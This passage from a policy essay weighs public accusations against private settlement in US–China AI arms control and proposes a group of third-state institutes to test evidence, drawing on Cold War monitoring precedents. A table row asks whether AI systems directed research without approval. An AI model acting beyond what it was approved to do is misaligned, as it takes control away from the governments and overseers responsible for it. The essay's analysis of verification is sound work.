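Parallel reports could also turn into an exchange of accusations. In December 2026, American agencies warned companies about new Chinese regulations, and China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards, as Sky News Arabia (2026) reported. Washington was also accusing Beijing of breaking a promise on rare earth supplies. Trump and Xi were still due to meet in Miami within days. Even hostile reports can alert other governments to a real dispute, especially if both sides must answer the same questions.

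That defence fails if one government answers every charge with a countercharge, whatever the other has done, because its accusations are then no evidence of the other's conduct. A third state could check whether the countercharges stop in years when the other government makes no charges, but that would take several years of reports.

A further objection, for which there is some evidence, is that public charges can harden disputes that a closed commission might settle. In 1978 the Carter administration told Congress that it had used the Standing Consultative Commission to object to the Soviet Union's use of an air-defence radar during missile tests, and that the activity had soon stopped. The Soviet government might have found it harder to back down if the accusation had been public.

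But private talks can also fail. The United States raised Russia's missile privately for 14 months without result before publishing its finding, whereas the Soviet Union gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar after years of public accusations. A reasonable compromise would give the parties six months to settle a dispute privately and then require each to publish its position, though a party could use those six months to finish the disputed activity.

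Six months is too long for the victim of an incident to wait, so the parties would have to warn an affected country at once and argue about blame later. Publishing individual warnings could discourage governments from sending them. Triolo told VOA that how long an incident channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. The parties could at first publish only the number of warnings, and agree not to use a warning as evidence against the government that sent it.

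### A technical group of third states

The six changes are unlikely to happen together. Third states might realistically hope for an American report with stated likelihoods and better evidence, briefings for a few more governments, and a Chinese report in whatever form Beijing chose. Agreed totals would also be valuable, but both parties would have to accept them.

As a modest alternative that needs less cooperation, five or six public institutes from countries with different political ties could form a technical group and publish their own reading of the evidence. They could buy satellite images, test open-weight AI models, pool incident records from their own countries and examine any data the parties released. They could use the American likelihood scale and publish any disagreements among themselves.

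Third states have tried this kind of work before. In 1976 a group of scientific experts from many countries began work in Geneva on exchanging seismic data, and the CTBTO's network later built on their designs. In 1986 the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania offered to help monitor a halt to American and Soviet nuclear tests. The offer failed, partly because monitoring at the test sites needed the two powers' consent. A similar group for AI should therefore begin with evidence it can obtain without permission.

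The group should also use only evidence it can publish. It would have to do without secret intelligence, but readers could check everything it wrote, and no government could influence it with a selective briefing.

The group would be better at testing accusations than at finding violations. Suppose it detected 20% of real violations, raised a false alarm in 1% of other cases, and made errors independent of American ones. If an American accusation had raised the probability of a violation from 10% to 57%, the group's support would raise it to 96%, while finding nothing would lower it only to 52%. Without an American accusation, finding nothing would lower the probability from 10% to 8.2%.

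| Question | Improved national reports | Third-state group |
|---|---|---|
| Could a data centre have broken a training cap? | Yes, with public images | Yes, with the same images |
| Did it break the cap? | A stated likelihood, based partly on secret evidence | Rarely |
| Did AI systems direct research without approval? | Mostly the accuser's word | No |
| Did an incident affect a third state? | Only if a party knew and published it | Yes, if the victim shared its records |
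| Did one party warn the other? | Yes, if both published matching lists | No |
| Are both parties hiding a breach? | No | Only if it left public traces |

The group would face pressure. The United States or China could threaten a member's trade or its access to chips, and a small institute might soften its wording. Having members from several regions and a rule that no single government can block publication would reduce that risk but not remove it.

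Some Chinese statements suggest that Beijing might tolerate such a group. China and the Netherlands have jointly supported multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the United Nations, according to the Egyptian site El Balad (2026). Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued that more countries should have a say in AI discussions and that governments cannot learn how risks develop without a record of past cases (华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). Beijing's willingness to give the group data would be a better test of its support.

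The group could start without either power. Australia should already have its own records of the Medicare breach, and it could share them so that the other members can look for the same pattern in their own systems.
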